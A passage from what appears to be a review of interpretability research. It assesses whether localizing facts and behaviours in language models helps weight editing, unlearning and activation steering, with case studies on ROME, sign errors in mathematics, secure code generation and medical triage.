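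Hase and colleagues' proposed explanation is roughly that many layers could store a given fact and some happen to do so. They leave this as a hypothesis because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, and rearranging layers usually damages a model.

A difference in scale does not seem to explain why causal tracing fails to predict where edits work. *But is it really in Rome?*, a forum post about the method, notes that the usual implementation of causal tracing restores ten layers at once and so does not single out one layer, while ROME edits only one. But when Hase and colleagues traced and edited groups of five layers, tracing predicted edit success no better.

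Tracing was useful in drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues object to using an individual trace to choose the layer, and to treating a successful edit as proof that the fact was stored at that layer.

### Better localization, better edits

An edit made away from where a fact is stored may override the fact but leave it recoverable, so location could matter more for removing knowledge than for changing an answer. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mechanistic Unlearning* on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They distinguish the components that look up a fact from those that later turn it into an answer. They argue that methods such as causal tracing tend to find the second group because it affects the output more directly.

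In one task, the researchers changed the sport that a model associated with 16 or 64 athletes. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport and chose the MLPs where probe accuracy rose steeply. They fine-tuned only those MLPs and compared the result with fine-tuning the same number of parameters chosen by causal tracing. They then tested whether the edits carried over to multiple-choice questions, a format not used in the editing. The lookup edits beat other methods by more than 40% in accuracy on the new answers.

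Next they retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits. Probes supported the same explanation, since the original sport was still almost perfectly readable in early layers after the tracing-guided edits. Lookup edits did not have an advantage on every task. For example, most choices of location did about equally well when the task was to change the sport of every basketball player.

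Guo and colleagues also found that tracing-guided edits were often no better than updating the whole model, which fits with Hase and colleagues' result. The controlled experiments in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) did not support the assumption that finding and changing specific parameters removes knowledge effectively.

Such studies are difficult because nobody knows where an ordinary model really stores a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training invented people's personal data into randomly chosen weights of two models. They then measured, as an AUROC, whether an unlearning method changed those weights more than others. The existing methods scored close to chance, with the best at 0.515 for email addresses in the smaller model. A simple method that was given the location of the data scored 0.915,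 and its deletions of email addresses were the hardest to undo by further training. For phone and driver's licence numbers, the best existing method's deletions were equally hard to undo.

So knowing the exact location can help with erasure. The experiment is a weaker test of causal tracing, because the data were scattered over nearly all layers, and AlphaEdit, the tracing-based method it included, used layers recommended by earlier work instead of layers chosen by a new trace.

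### Circuits and matched baselines

Recent work has moved from single layers to circuits, networks of connected components that carry out a task. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, target a common failure of edits. For example, an edited model may name the new prime minister correctly but still give the old party when asked which party the prime minister leads. Their method, MCircKE, estimates which connections matter for such a multi-step question using EAP-IG, a gradient-based approximation to patching. It then trains small weight changes only in the modules on those connections. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 cases in GPT-2 Large.

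| Part of the model updated | Recall of the edited fact | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Equally many random connections | 26.4% | 15.1% |
| All MLPs | 58.9% | 26.0% |
| Everything | 61.4% | 39.3% |

Multi-step accuracy was lower on the full benchmark of 3,000 cases, at 50.4%, but the best earlier method reached only 35.0%. The random control makes this some of the clearest evidence that localization can improve an edit. However, the method finds its circuit using multi-step questions, so the choice of components is fitted to the kind of question in the test.

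A similar comparison on other interventions gave a different result. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present CircuitKIT, a library that finds circuits and uses them to modify models, in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They fine-tuned the 30% of components that a selection method ranked as most important and compared this with fine-tuning a random 30%. The average difference in task accuracy was −0.001 over 16 combinations of method and model. Both protected general language ability better than training all the weights did, so the benefit came from freezing 70% of the model, not from the choice of which components to train.

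Pruning, which removes components to make a model smaller, did depend on the choice. With 30% removed from a Llama model, the best circuit method kept 98.6% of the original accuracy on a question-answering task, compared with 51.9% for random removal. A standard method that doesn't use circuits did better, at 102.7%. EAP-IG, the technique behind MCircKE, kept only 57.1%. Across ten methods, those whose circuits better reproduced the model's behaviour under patching tended to prune worse (rank correlation −0.78), though this result is from one model and one task. Seth and colleagues' library can also edit facts, but their experiments didn't test this.

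As of 2026, a good localization result is a reason to try an edit at that location, but only a comparison with equally large edits elsewhere can show whether the location helped.

### What else the edits changed

ROME did little damage to neighbouring facts, which are facts about subjects similar to the edited one. The share that the model still answered correctly fell by 2.7 percentage points in GPT-2 XL and by 4.1 in GPT-J. Nearly every editing method looked harmless on an older benchmark that checks randomly chosen unrelated facts. Meng and colleagues judged that measure too insensitive because damage is most likely among similar subjects.

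Facts that should change along with the edited one are a bigger problem. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a ROME edit works in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL, models edited with ROME recalled 61.5% of edited facts but answered only 12.5% of the multi-step questions that depended on them. MCircKE narrowed the gap, with scores of 73.9% and 49.0%.

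General ability seems to survive a single edit. The five methods that Zhao and colleagues checked, including ROME and MCircKE, changed scores on two broad knowledge and reasoning tests by at most 1.24%. Making many edits is riskier because each one overwrites weights that the model also uses for other things. Newer methods try to limit this damage. WISE keeps new facts in a separate memory, and AlphaEdit restricts its changes to directions that should not affect other knowledge. But when Boglioni and colleagues used AlphaEdit to remove many people's data, stronger settings erased the data it was meant to keep almost as fast as the data it was meant to remove. Zhao and colleagues tested MCircKE only on single edits, so we don't know whether it could handle thousands.

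The model also affects the result. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied only the model, keeping the data and the three unlearning methods fixed. With every method, models that represented different knowledge more separately lost less of the knowledge they were meant to keep.

ROME passes the localization stage, although a fact's location did not predict where edits would work. It also passes the intervention stage, which here involves changing weights instead of steering. It fails the off-target check because it leaves related facts inconsistent. Meng and colleagues did not test decoding, nor did they test general ability after many edits.

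## Sign errors in mathematics: located in five models, steerable in four

Hase and colleagues found that a fact's location hardly predicts where a weight edit will work. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, asked a similar question about steering. They studied a single-token error in which a language model, in the middle of a long calculation, writes a minus instead of a plus, or the reverse, and then does the rest of the arithmetic correctly.

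One of the two tasks was to compute determinants, single numbers calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a 4×4 grid, the standard method combines four terms with alternating signs. On one problem, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B got the size of every term right but subtracted the third term, −120, instead of adding it.

| | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 345 − 160 − 120 + 18 | 83 |
| Qwen's solution | 345 − 160 + 120 + 18 | 323 |

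The other task was integration by parts, a calculus rule that introduces a minus sign with each use: ∫u dv = uv − ∫v du.

Five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters attempted 18,145 problems. Language-model judges identified the solutions whose only error was a sign, and people decided the ambiguous cases. These solutions, together with correct ones for comparison, made up 3,253 cases. Agarwal and colleagues used 1,000 of them to choose layers and settings and held out the other 2,253. Before scoring each model's held-out cases, they fixed six predictions about that model and the threshold for passing each one.

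Nearly all measurements came from replays, in which the researchers fed a model its own solution up to the token before the sign and read or changed the activations there. Their main measure was the lead, which is the logit of the sign the model originally wrote minus the logit of the other sign. An intervention flips a sign when it pushes the lead across zero.

### Where the sign appears

To find when a model settles on a sign, the researchers applied the logit lens at every layer and noted where the sign's lead was largest. In each of the ten combinations of model and task, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers for 70 to 100% of errors. Correct signs peaked just as late, except in Gemma's determinants. Signs in plain subtraction problems also peaked this late in four of the five models. Late peaks are therefore a feature of writing signs in general and are not specific to errors.

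A second readout, direct logit attribution, divides the lead among the layers. Since the residual stream is a sum, one can calculate how much each MLP's output adds to the logit of one sign relative to the other. This singled out two or three late layers in each model. The next table shows the average contribution of one such layer to the written sign's lead on determinant errors.

| Layer | When the model wrote a minus | When it wrote a plus | Type |
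|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 75 | +1.74 | −0.72 | stamp |
| Gemma, layer 58 | +2.18 | −0.98 | stamp |
| Llama, layer 79 | +1.13 | +2.99 | amplifier |
| Phi-4, layer 39 | +0.97 | +1.56 | amplifier |
| Mistral, layer 39 | +0.18 | −0.14 | unclear |

A stamp favours a minus whichever sign the model is writing, so its contribution turns negative when the model writes a plus. An amplifier strengthens whichever sign is already ahead. The type can depend on the cases. Gemma's layer 58, for example, acted as an amplifier on correct solutions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that models learn to favour a minus from mathematical text, which marks negative results with a sign but usually leaves positive ones bare. They have not checked this against training data, though one of Qwen's stamps was already present before chat training.

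Both readouts are observational. The causal test was to remove the plus-or-minus component from five late layers at once and compare the effect with that of removing it from random sets of five layers. In Llama's integration errors, the wrong sign's lead fell by 7.09 logits, from 14.61 to 7.52, compared with an average drop of 0.29 for the random sets. The results were very different in other models.

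### Removing the minus

For steering, Agarwal and colleagues built a direction d from the unembedding: the vector for "−" minus the vector for "+", rescaled to length 1. At two of the late layers they replaced the MLP's output m with

m′ = m − α(m·d)d

At α = 1 this is the projection described earlier, and higher strengths overshoot zero. If a layer's output has a component of 2 along d, α = 1 reduces it to 0 and α = 3 changes it to −4.

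The table gives the determinant results. The ablation columns show the average change in the wrong sign's lead on held-out errors, and the last column shows how many held-out wrong minuses flipped at α = 3.

| Model | Errors that peak late | Ablating the chosen layers | Ablating random layers | Wrong minuses flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | −1.24 | +0.49 | 17 of 41 (41%) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | −2.52 | −0.42 | 6 of 25 (24%) |
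| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | −4.25 | −0.67 | 42 of 121 (35%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | −0.32 | −0.23 | 39 of 114 (34%) |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | −0.19 | −2.70 | 5 of 122 (4%) |

On integration by parts, steering flipped 93% of held-out wrong minuses in Llama (13 of 14), 70% in Mistral, 54% in Gemma, 40% in Qwen and 4% in Phi-4. Across both tasks, steering success ranged from 4 to 93%, while late peaks were common in all five models. Phi-4 had the highest share of late peaks on determinants and tied for the highest on integration, yet it was by far the hardest to steer. Even with the discovery cases included, steering flipped only 6 of its 173 wrong minuses on determinants and 4 of 108 on integration.

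Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a well-located behaviour may still resist steering. But their measure of location is weak because it records when the lead peaks, not how few components produce it, and it relies on the logit lens, which is evidence of decoding under the four-stage standard. In the causal test on Phi-4, removing random layers weakened the wrong sign more than removing the chosen ones, so Phi-4 fails at localization before it fails at steering. Mistral is arguably better evidence that the two stages are separate, because it steered well even though ablating its chosen layers had hardly more effect than ablating random ones.

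A change of the same size in a random direction flipped 1 of 923 wrong minuses. This rules out general disturbance, but the control is weak because a random direction in thousands of dimensions barely affects the difference between two particular tokens. Applying the formula at middle layers also did almost nothing, but the formula subtracts a multiple of what a layer has itself written along d, and those layers had written little. An equally large change along d at other layers would better test whether the location mattered.

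The Phi-4 result is more credible because the frozen prediction was that steering would flip at most 10% of cases. Across all five models, 23 of 29 scored predictions came true, with five near misses and one clear miss. Some pass marks were lenient. Gemma's steering needed to flip only 5% of cases, and Qwen's had no minimum. Llama's steering prediction for determinants was exploratory and added later. The paper gives two different pairs of frozen layers for Gemma, so Gemma's four near misses are hard to interpret.

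### Why Phi-4 resists

Steering did affect Phi-4's output. On determinants, it reduced the lead of the wrong minus sign by 8.8 logits on average, nearly twice the 4.5 in Llama. But Phi-4 started from a median lead of 17.8 logits, compared with roughly 5.5 to 7.5 in Gemma, Llama and Qwen and less in Mistral. Each logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so a lead of 17.8 means odds of more than 50 million to one. At α = 3, steering left about 58% of the original lead, or about 10.3 logits from a start of 17.8, which is still far from zero. In the discovery cases, the only two signs that flipped started with leads of 3.5 and 3.75.

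Phi-4 also writes the sign across about 15 layers, and the two steered layers account for only 19% of the MLPs' positive contributions on determinants and 26% on integration. Even replacing the outputs of all 15 layers with their averages lowered the lead by only 1.34 logits on determinants, and it made the wrong sign stronger on integration.

That is puzzling, because removing the layers that write the sign should remove most of the lead. The ablation method may partly explain it. Phi-4 wrote a minus in most of these cases, so a layer's average output could also favour a minus, and replacing the layer's output with that average would leave much of the push towards a minus in place. The other possible explanation is self-repair, in which backup components compensate for the ablated layers.

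McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, described self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual sentences. When they ablated an attention layer that supported the answer, a later one increased its support. Late MLPs that had been lowering the answer's score also lowered it less. As a result, a layer's direct contribution to the output was a poor guide to the effect of removing it.

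Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured the effect for single attention heads on ordinary text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They define self-repair as the change in the answer's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred in several model families but varied widely between tokens, and sometimes more than made up for the loss. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalization, which divides the residual stream by its size before the unembedding. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the division magnifies what remains.

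*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) suggests that much of this compensation comes from counterweights rather than a reaction to damage. Counterweights are components that already oppose a signal in the intact model, in proportion to its strength. Suppose one layer adds 10 logits to an answer and a later layer responds by subtracting 4, for a total of 6. Deleting the first layer also removes the subtraction, so the answer loses only 6 logits, and the 4-logit difference looks like repair.

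Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false questions by varying the strength λ of the main signal from 1, its normal value, to −1, its value for the opposite answer. If a component only switches on after damage, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. Instead, the contributions followed straight lines:

contribution = own + γλ

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is negative for a counterweight. Of 81 directions downstream of the main signal in four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The lines also predicted responses at intermediate strengths that the researchers had left out of the fit. They found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation, but they mostly replaced signals instead of deleting them, which need not shrink the stream. The main evidence comes from one task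 and one answer token.

If compensation works this way, it weakens a steering push by a predictable fraction, and a stronger push can overcome it. Deletion is also a crude test, because setting an activation to zero or to its average removes a different amount of signal on each prompt.

For Llama, the weak effects of single-layer ablations can be explained by several layers each contributing part of the wrong sign's logit, which is a simpler explanation than the self-repair Agarwal and colleagues propose. On integration errors, removing layer 79 alone lowered that logit by 3.46, and removing layer 78 alone lowered it by 2.62. These add up to 6.08, most of the 7.09 drop when all five layers were removed together.

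A map of where the sign is written doesn't show the lead or any compensation, so one has to measure them, and a weak trial push seems a good way to start. In *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026), the response to a weak push was the best predictor of the outcome of stronger steering, and location added little to the predictions. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) predicts a direction's effect at each token position, and steering at the highest-scoring positions beat steering at random ones in 19 of 20 settings.

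Even so, a trial push does not always show how strong the steering must be. In an exploratory test on Phi-4, Agarwal and colleagues set the strength for each case from its lead and its measured response to weaker steering. This flipped only 5 of 10 determinant errors and 2 of 6 integration errors, because the response tapered off at high strengths. Steering a single layer at α = 12, four times the normal maximum, flipped 12 of 57 determinant errors and 29 of 40 integration errors. Phi-4 can therefore be steered, but only with a push large enough to overwhelm the lead.

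### Right minuses break too

Agarwal and colleagues also applied the same push, at α = 3, to correct solutions in the four models that responded. The table covers determinants, with discovery and held-out cases combined.

| Model | Wrong minuses flipped | Right minuses broken | Right pluses broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 33 of 84 (39%) | 74 of 126 (59%) | 6 of 62 (10%) |
| Qwen | 11 of 39 (28%) | 66 of 159 (42%) | 0 of 29 |
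| Llama | 42 of 121 (35%) | 131 of 138 (95%) | 0 of 72 |
| Mistral | 62 of 185 (34%) | 92 of 147 (63%) | 42 of 53 (79%) |
| Phi-4 | 6 of 173 (3%) | 2 of 176 (1%) | 1 of 23 (4%) |

In Llama, the intervention left every correct plus intact but flipped 29 of 68 wrong pluses (43%), so its effects are not confined to minus signs. It also does not distinguish wrong minuses from correct ones, because d is the difference between the vectors for "−" and "+", and that difference contains no information about which sign is correct. In all four steerable models, the intervention changed a larger share of correct minuses than of wrong ones, and in Mistral it also changed most of the correct pluses. A few flips did not correct the error, including 9 of Llama's 42.

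The chosen layers may not contain the missing information. The researchers copied average activations from correct solutions into runs with errors, and at Llama's layer 79 this flipped 27 of 189 signs. But the correct solutions had a different mix of pluses and minuses. When the researchers used only correct solutions in which the model had written the same sign, copying the activations fixed just 8 errors, and the wrong sign's lead over the correct one grew on average.

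On Llama's integration problems, steering corrected 21 of 26 wrong minus signs and broke all 24 right ones. If Llama wrote 100 minus signs and 90 were right, steering at these rates would correct about 8 of the 10 wrong ones and break all 90 right ones, reducing the number correct from 90 to about 8. It would help only if more than about 55% of the minus signs were wrong to begin with. The breakage rate comes from few cases, 23 from the discovery set and one held out, but steering also broke 131 of 138 right minus signs on determinants.

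Qwen's integration problems are the exception. Steering corrected 13 of 35 wrong minus signs and broke none of 50 correct ones. That is encouraging, but 50 cases are too few to show a net benefit, because the true breakage rate could still be as high as about 6%. At that rate, if 90 of 100 minus signs were correct, steering would break about 5 of them while correcting about 4 of the 10 wrong ones.

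All these figures come from replayed text, and a success means that the preferred sign changed at one token. They do not measure whether the model would go on to reach the right final answer. A small trial with freely generated solutions gave results consistent with the replays, but at high strengths the solutions often ended without a readable answer, so the researchers could not score them at scale. The results also concern one kind of mistake, which stronger models may not make. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made no sign errors on the benchmark that the determinant task came from.

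### Secure code: choosing heads by a causal test

Agarwal and colleagues chose their layers mainly by reading activations. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, compared that approach with choosing components by intervention. They wanted to stop Llama-3.1-8B from writing Python code with security flaws, and studied five types of flaw.

They trained a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to tell secure code from insecure code. They then switched off the 256 heads with the most accurate probes, one at a time, and measured how much the model's preference for a secure program over an insecure one changed. A head's probe accuracy was unrelated to its effect on that preference, with a rank correlation between −0.07 and 0.02 for every type of flaw. The head with the largest effect was never among the 60 with the most accurate probes.

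Next, Yan and Yao steered with the same kind of difference-of-means vector, either at the heads with the best probes or at those with the largest causal effects. A code analyser checked the programs for flaws, and GPT-4.1 judged whether they performed the requested task.

| Type of flaw | Insecure: unsteered | Insecure: probe-chosen | Insecure: causally chosen | Correct: unsteered | Correct: probe-chosen | Correct: causally chosen |
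|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9% | 34.3% | 27.1% | 72.9% | 77.1% | 54.3% |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% | 52.9% | 17.6% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 78.4% |
| Code injection | 51.0% | 45.1% | 33.3% | 25.5% | 25.5% | 9.8% |
| Certificate checks | 5.9% | 9.8% | 7.8% | 41.2% | 55.2% | 60.8% |
| Unsafe loading of data | 64.7% | 23.5% | 19.6% | 58.8% | 70.6% | 54.9% |

Steering at the causally chosen heads reduced the average rate of insecure code from 41.9% to 21.1%, while steering at the probe-chosen heads reduced it only to 33.1%. In this case, the better localization method led to stronger steering, but it also did more harm, making correct programs rarer for four of the five types. The probe-chosen heads scored higher for three types on a measure that combines security and correctness.

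The comparison does not isolate the choice of heads. Yan and Yao picked the best number of heads and steering strength for each method using the test questions themselves, with only 51 to 70 questions per type. For three types, they also steered the causally chosen heads more strongly. The causal ranking might have done better if it had covered the other 768 heads.

To reduce the harm, Yan and Yao added a second vector for correctness, at heads chosen by a separate causal test. For unsafe data loading, this eliminated detected flaws and raised correctness to 94.1%. When they chose the settings on separate data, the combined score was still higher than the unsteered model's for four of the five types, all except path traversal.

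In the sign-error study, decoding passes in all five models, although the researchers decoded the sign itself, not whether it was wrong. Localization passes in Llama, in Gemma, and on Qwen's determinant problems, is doubtful in Mistral, and fails in Phi-4. Steering passes in four models and fails in Phi-4 at the strengths fixed in advance. The off-target check fails in the four steerable models because steering also breaks correct minus signs, though Qwen's integration problems are a promising exception. Agarwal and colleagues did not test effects on unrelated tasks.

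## Missed emergencies in medical triage: decoded but mostly not corrected

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) applied methods similar to those used for sign errors to medical triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. It reports that a probe separated dangerous cases from harmless ones almost perfectly, while the model itself missed more than half of the dangerous ones. Four ways of intervening on model internals corrected only a minority of the misses. Other papers now cite the study as evidence that being able to decode a property does not mean being able to control it. However, both the decoding result and the failure to correct are less certain than the headline figures suggest.

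### The cases and the keyword search

The study used 400 short patient messages and notes. One physician wrote 200 of them, and the other 200 were anonymized messages from patients in Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians judged whether each case contained a hazard that required action and found 144, ranging from anaphylaxis and overdoses to unfilled prescriptions and privacy problems.

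The general-purpose model Qwen 2.5 7B and Steerling-8B, a concept bottleneck model from Guide Labs, assessed the cases in free text. Steerling-8B passes part of its computation through 33,732 named concepts, and researchers can read and overwrite the strength of each one. A simple program then counted an answer as a detection if it contained a phrase such as "call 911", "ambulance" or "call your doctor".

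| Model | Hazards flagged | Benign cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51 of 144 (35%) | 78 of 256 (30%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65 of 144 (45%) | 40 of 256 (16%) |

Steerling flagged hazards only slightly more often than benign cases, so many of its "correct detections" may have been luck.

The keyword search also missed good answers. The prompt told the models that a care coordinator had shared the message, so they often replied with advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which was not on the keyword list. When Basu and colleagues rescored Qwen's answers with a better parser, its detections rose from 65 (45%) to 105 (73%). If those 105 include the original 65, then 40 of Qwen's 79 recorded misses were scoring errors. The headline figures and the steering results all use the original parser.

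### What the probe could have learned

Basu and colleagues trained a linear probe at each of Qwen's 28 layers to predict the physicians' hazard label from that layer's activations, averaged over all input tokens. The best probe, at layer 23, reached an AUROC of 0.982 on held-out cases. They subtracted Qwen's detection rate of 45% from this AUROC and called the difference of 53 percentage points a knowledge-action gap.

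That subtraction mixes two quantities. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, while sensitivity is the share of hazards flagged at a particular threshold. A model that flagged every case would have a sensitivity of 100% and an AUROC of 0.5. For a detector that only outputs yes or no, AUROC equals the average of sensitivity and specificity (the share of benign cases left unflagged). For Qwen's answers, this gives (0.451 + 0.844)/2, or about 0.65. The gap in AUROC is therefore about 33 points, even before any correction for the parser.

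A bigger problem is that the two sources contained very different shares of hazards.

| Source | Hazards | Benign cases | Share of hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a physician | 132 | 68 | 66% |
| Real patient messages | 12 | 188 | 6% |

A probe can exploit this difference by recognizing where a text came from, a problem known as confounding by source. Suppose a detector gives every physician-written case a score of 1 and every real message a score of 0. The paper does not calculate how well it would do, but the published case counts are enough to work it out:

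- There are 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs of one hazard and one benign case.
- In 132 × 188 = 24,816 pairs, the hazard is physician-written and the benign case is a real message, so the detector orders them correctly.
- In (132 × 68) + (12 × 188) = 11,232 pairs, both cases come from the same source and tie. Ties count half, which adds 5,616.
- The AUROC is (24,816 + 5,616)/36,864, or about 0.83.

This detector would also flag 132 of the 144 hazards, twice as many as Qwen did, without using any information about the patient's condition.

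Medical imaging offers a precedent. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, combined chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A neural network trained on the combined set scored 0.931 on new images from both hospitals together, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the National Institutes of Health. Another network correctly identified an X-ray's hospital more than 99.9% of the time. To test the effect of the imbalance, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. A tenfold difference in prevalence improved results on new images from the same two hospitals, but not on images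 from a third.

Testing on held-out cases doesn't reveal the problem. *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (2026) explains that a random split keeps each test sample out of training but leaves in other samples from the same source, usually with the same label. Bootstrap intervals, which Basu and colleagues used for their AUROC, don't reveal it either, because every resampled dataset has the same imbalance.

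*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning questions from three different benchmarks, one for each type, so reasoning type is completely confounded with source. A probe on Qwen3-14B identified the type with 100% accuracy, and accuracy fell to chance after the researchers removed whatever the source, the number of answer options and the response length could predict. They conclude that the probe had detected only format. But removing everything the source could predict also removes any real difference between the types, so the result shows only that the dataset can't separate format from reasoning type.

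The triage sources overlap enough that the AUROC can be computed within each one, which would be a better test. Basu and colleagues do not report those figures, but their overall result sets approximate lower limits. An AUROC of 0.982 means that the probe misordered about 680 of the 36,864 pairs. Even if all of those were among the 8,976 pairs within the physician-written half, the AUROC there would be about 0.92, so the probe must have picked up more than the source. If all the errors were among the 2,256 pairs of real messages, the AUROC there would be only about 0.70, or no better than chance at the lower end of the paper's confidence interval (0.968). These are worst cases, but a deployed system would have to handle real messages, and the study has only 12 hazards among them.

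Even a high score within the physician-written half would not show that Qwen had recognized the danger. The probe scored 0.964 at layer 0, where the model has done little or no processing. Activations averaged over all tokens there contain little more than which words the message uses. Hazards and benign cases probably differ in vocabulary, so a classifier given only how often each word appears might have done nearly as well. The triage study doesn't report either of the two controls that *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting test questions leaked into a model's training data, requires for a probe that compares two sets of texts. One is a random-label task like Hewitt and Liang's, and the other is the best classifier researchers can build from surface differences between the sets.

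*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that urgency is decodable. Its 60 vignettes come from a single corpus, which avoids the mix of sources. In two Gemma models and Qwen3-8B, probes on SAE features distinguished cases that could need emergency care from the others with AUROCs between 0.95 and 1.00. The sample is small, with 28 positive and 32 negative cases, and wording could still explain part of the result. The signal was also weaker at the last token of multiple-choice prompts, just before the model chose its answer. A property that can be decoded while the model processes a case may therefore be harder to decode at the point where it answers.

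### Errors corrected and correct answers broken

Evaluating an intervention meant to correct errors requires counting at least the wrong answers it corrects and the right answers it makes wrong. The net gain is the first count minus the second. As with the sign errors, percentages alone can mislead when right answers far outnumber wrong ones. Both counts also need to be compared with a random control.

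The table gives these counts for the triage study. The Steerling rows cover only the 132 physician-written hazards, and the Qwen rows cover all 144.

| Intervention | Misses corrected | Detections broken | Net | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 | 26 corrected, 29 broken |
| Qwen: SAE features, at 1 or 2 times their usual level | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 | 0 corrected, 0 broken |
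| Qwen: patching, α = 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 | not reported |
| Qwen: patching, α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 | not reported |
| Qwen: separator vector, α = 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 | 7 corrected, 7 broken |
| Qwen: separator vector, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 | not run |

### Concept steering

For each case, Basu and colleagues selected the 20 concepts whose strength differed most between hazards Steerling had flagged and those it had missed, leaving the case itself out of the comparison. They then set these concepts to fixed values from 0 to 1. Setting them to 0 worked best, which is odd, because switching off hazard concepts should make the model less likely to flag a hazard. Setting random concepts to 0 corrected more misses, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.84).

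Chance could produce much the same pattern. Steerling flagged 47 of the 132 physician-written hazards, or 36%. If it gave a fresh answer to each case with a 36% chance of flagging it, it would correct about 30 of the 85 misses and miss about 30 of the 47 hazards it had caught. The random concepts came close, with 26 corrections and 29 new misses. The baseline answers were sampled randomly, so an intervention could produce such counts just by making the model sample again.

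The selected concepts were also poor targets because they hardly distinguished detected cases from missed ones, with average strengths of 0.053 and 0.051, respectively. Setting a concept to 1 pushed it to 1.6 times the highest value that any concept reached naturally. A more cautious version used the 95th percentile of values in detected cases, but it still made more correct answers wrong (24) than it corrected (19).

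### The SAE that changed nothing

No SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B was available, so Basu and colleagues trained their own at layer 14. It had 16,384 features but was trained on only 62,662 tokens, fewer than four per feature, all from the same 400 cases. It was also far from sparse, with an average of 1,455 active features per token, compared with 100 for the Qwen3 SAE in the study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues.

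Of the 16,384 features, 3,695 were statistically associated with hazards. That test used the same mix of sources as the probe, so some of these features may have tracked the source rather than the hazard. The researchers fixed the top 20 features at their average level in detected cases, then at twice that level, and replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction. None of the 144 hazard cases switched between flagged and unflagged.

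Basu and colleagues suggest that information bypassed layer 14 through the residual stream and that later layers compensated. But the intervention changed the residual stream, so if it replaced the stream at every token, there was no separate route around it. The intervention may have been too weak, since it set only 20 of 3,695 associated features, and to fairly ordinary levels. Or a coding error may have kept the change from reaching the output. A positive control, such as using the same code to steer a behaviour known to respond, could have ruled this out. Without one, the null result is weak evidence about SAE steering in general.

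### The separator vector

The two remaining methods, which the paper calls activation patching and the "truthfulness separator vector", both add a multiple of the difference between the mean activations for detected hazards and those for missed hazards. One does this at layer 22 and the other at layer 23. This similarity may explain why their net gains at α = 5 were so close (11 and 10). Activation patching usually means copying activations from another run, which the paper's method does not do.

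At α = 1 neither method had a net effect, but the comparison is flawed because Basu and colleagues sampled tokens at random for Qwen's baseline answers and always took the most probable token in the steering runs. That change alone can turn some misses into detections and vice versa. An unsteered run that always took the most probable token would have shown how many. The small, balanced counts at α = 1, including the random direction's 7 changes in each direction, could come entirely from this difference.

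The direction itself probably mattered at higher strengths. At α = 5, the separator vector gained 10 detections, while a random direction corrected 3 misses and lost 9 detections, a net loss of 6. At α = 10, the separator vector corrected 19 misses and lost 4 detections, raising Qwen's detection rate from 45% to 56%. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at that strength. A stronger random push would probably have done more damage, so this control probably wouldn't have reversed the result, but without it the size of the effect specific to the separator vector is uncertain.

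The parser affects these results too. Basu and colleagues used its keyword search to decide which cases counted as detected when they built the vector. About half of the supposed misses were apparently due to phrasing, so the vector could partly encode a preference for "call your doctor" over "contact the patient's provider", and some of the 19 corrections could be changes of wording. They argue that the parser's errors do not bias their estimates of the effects because it scored steered and unsteered answers alike, but this assumes that steering does not change the wording of answers. They also tested the vector on the same 144 hazards they used to build it, so its effect on new patients is unknown.

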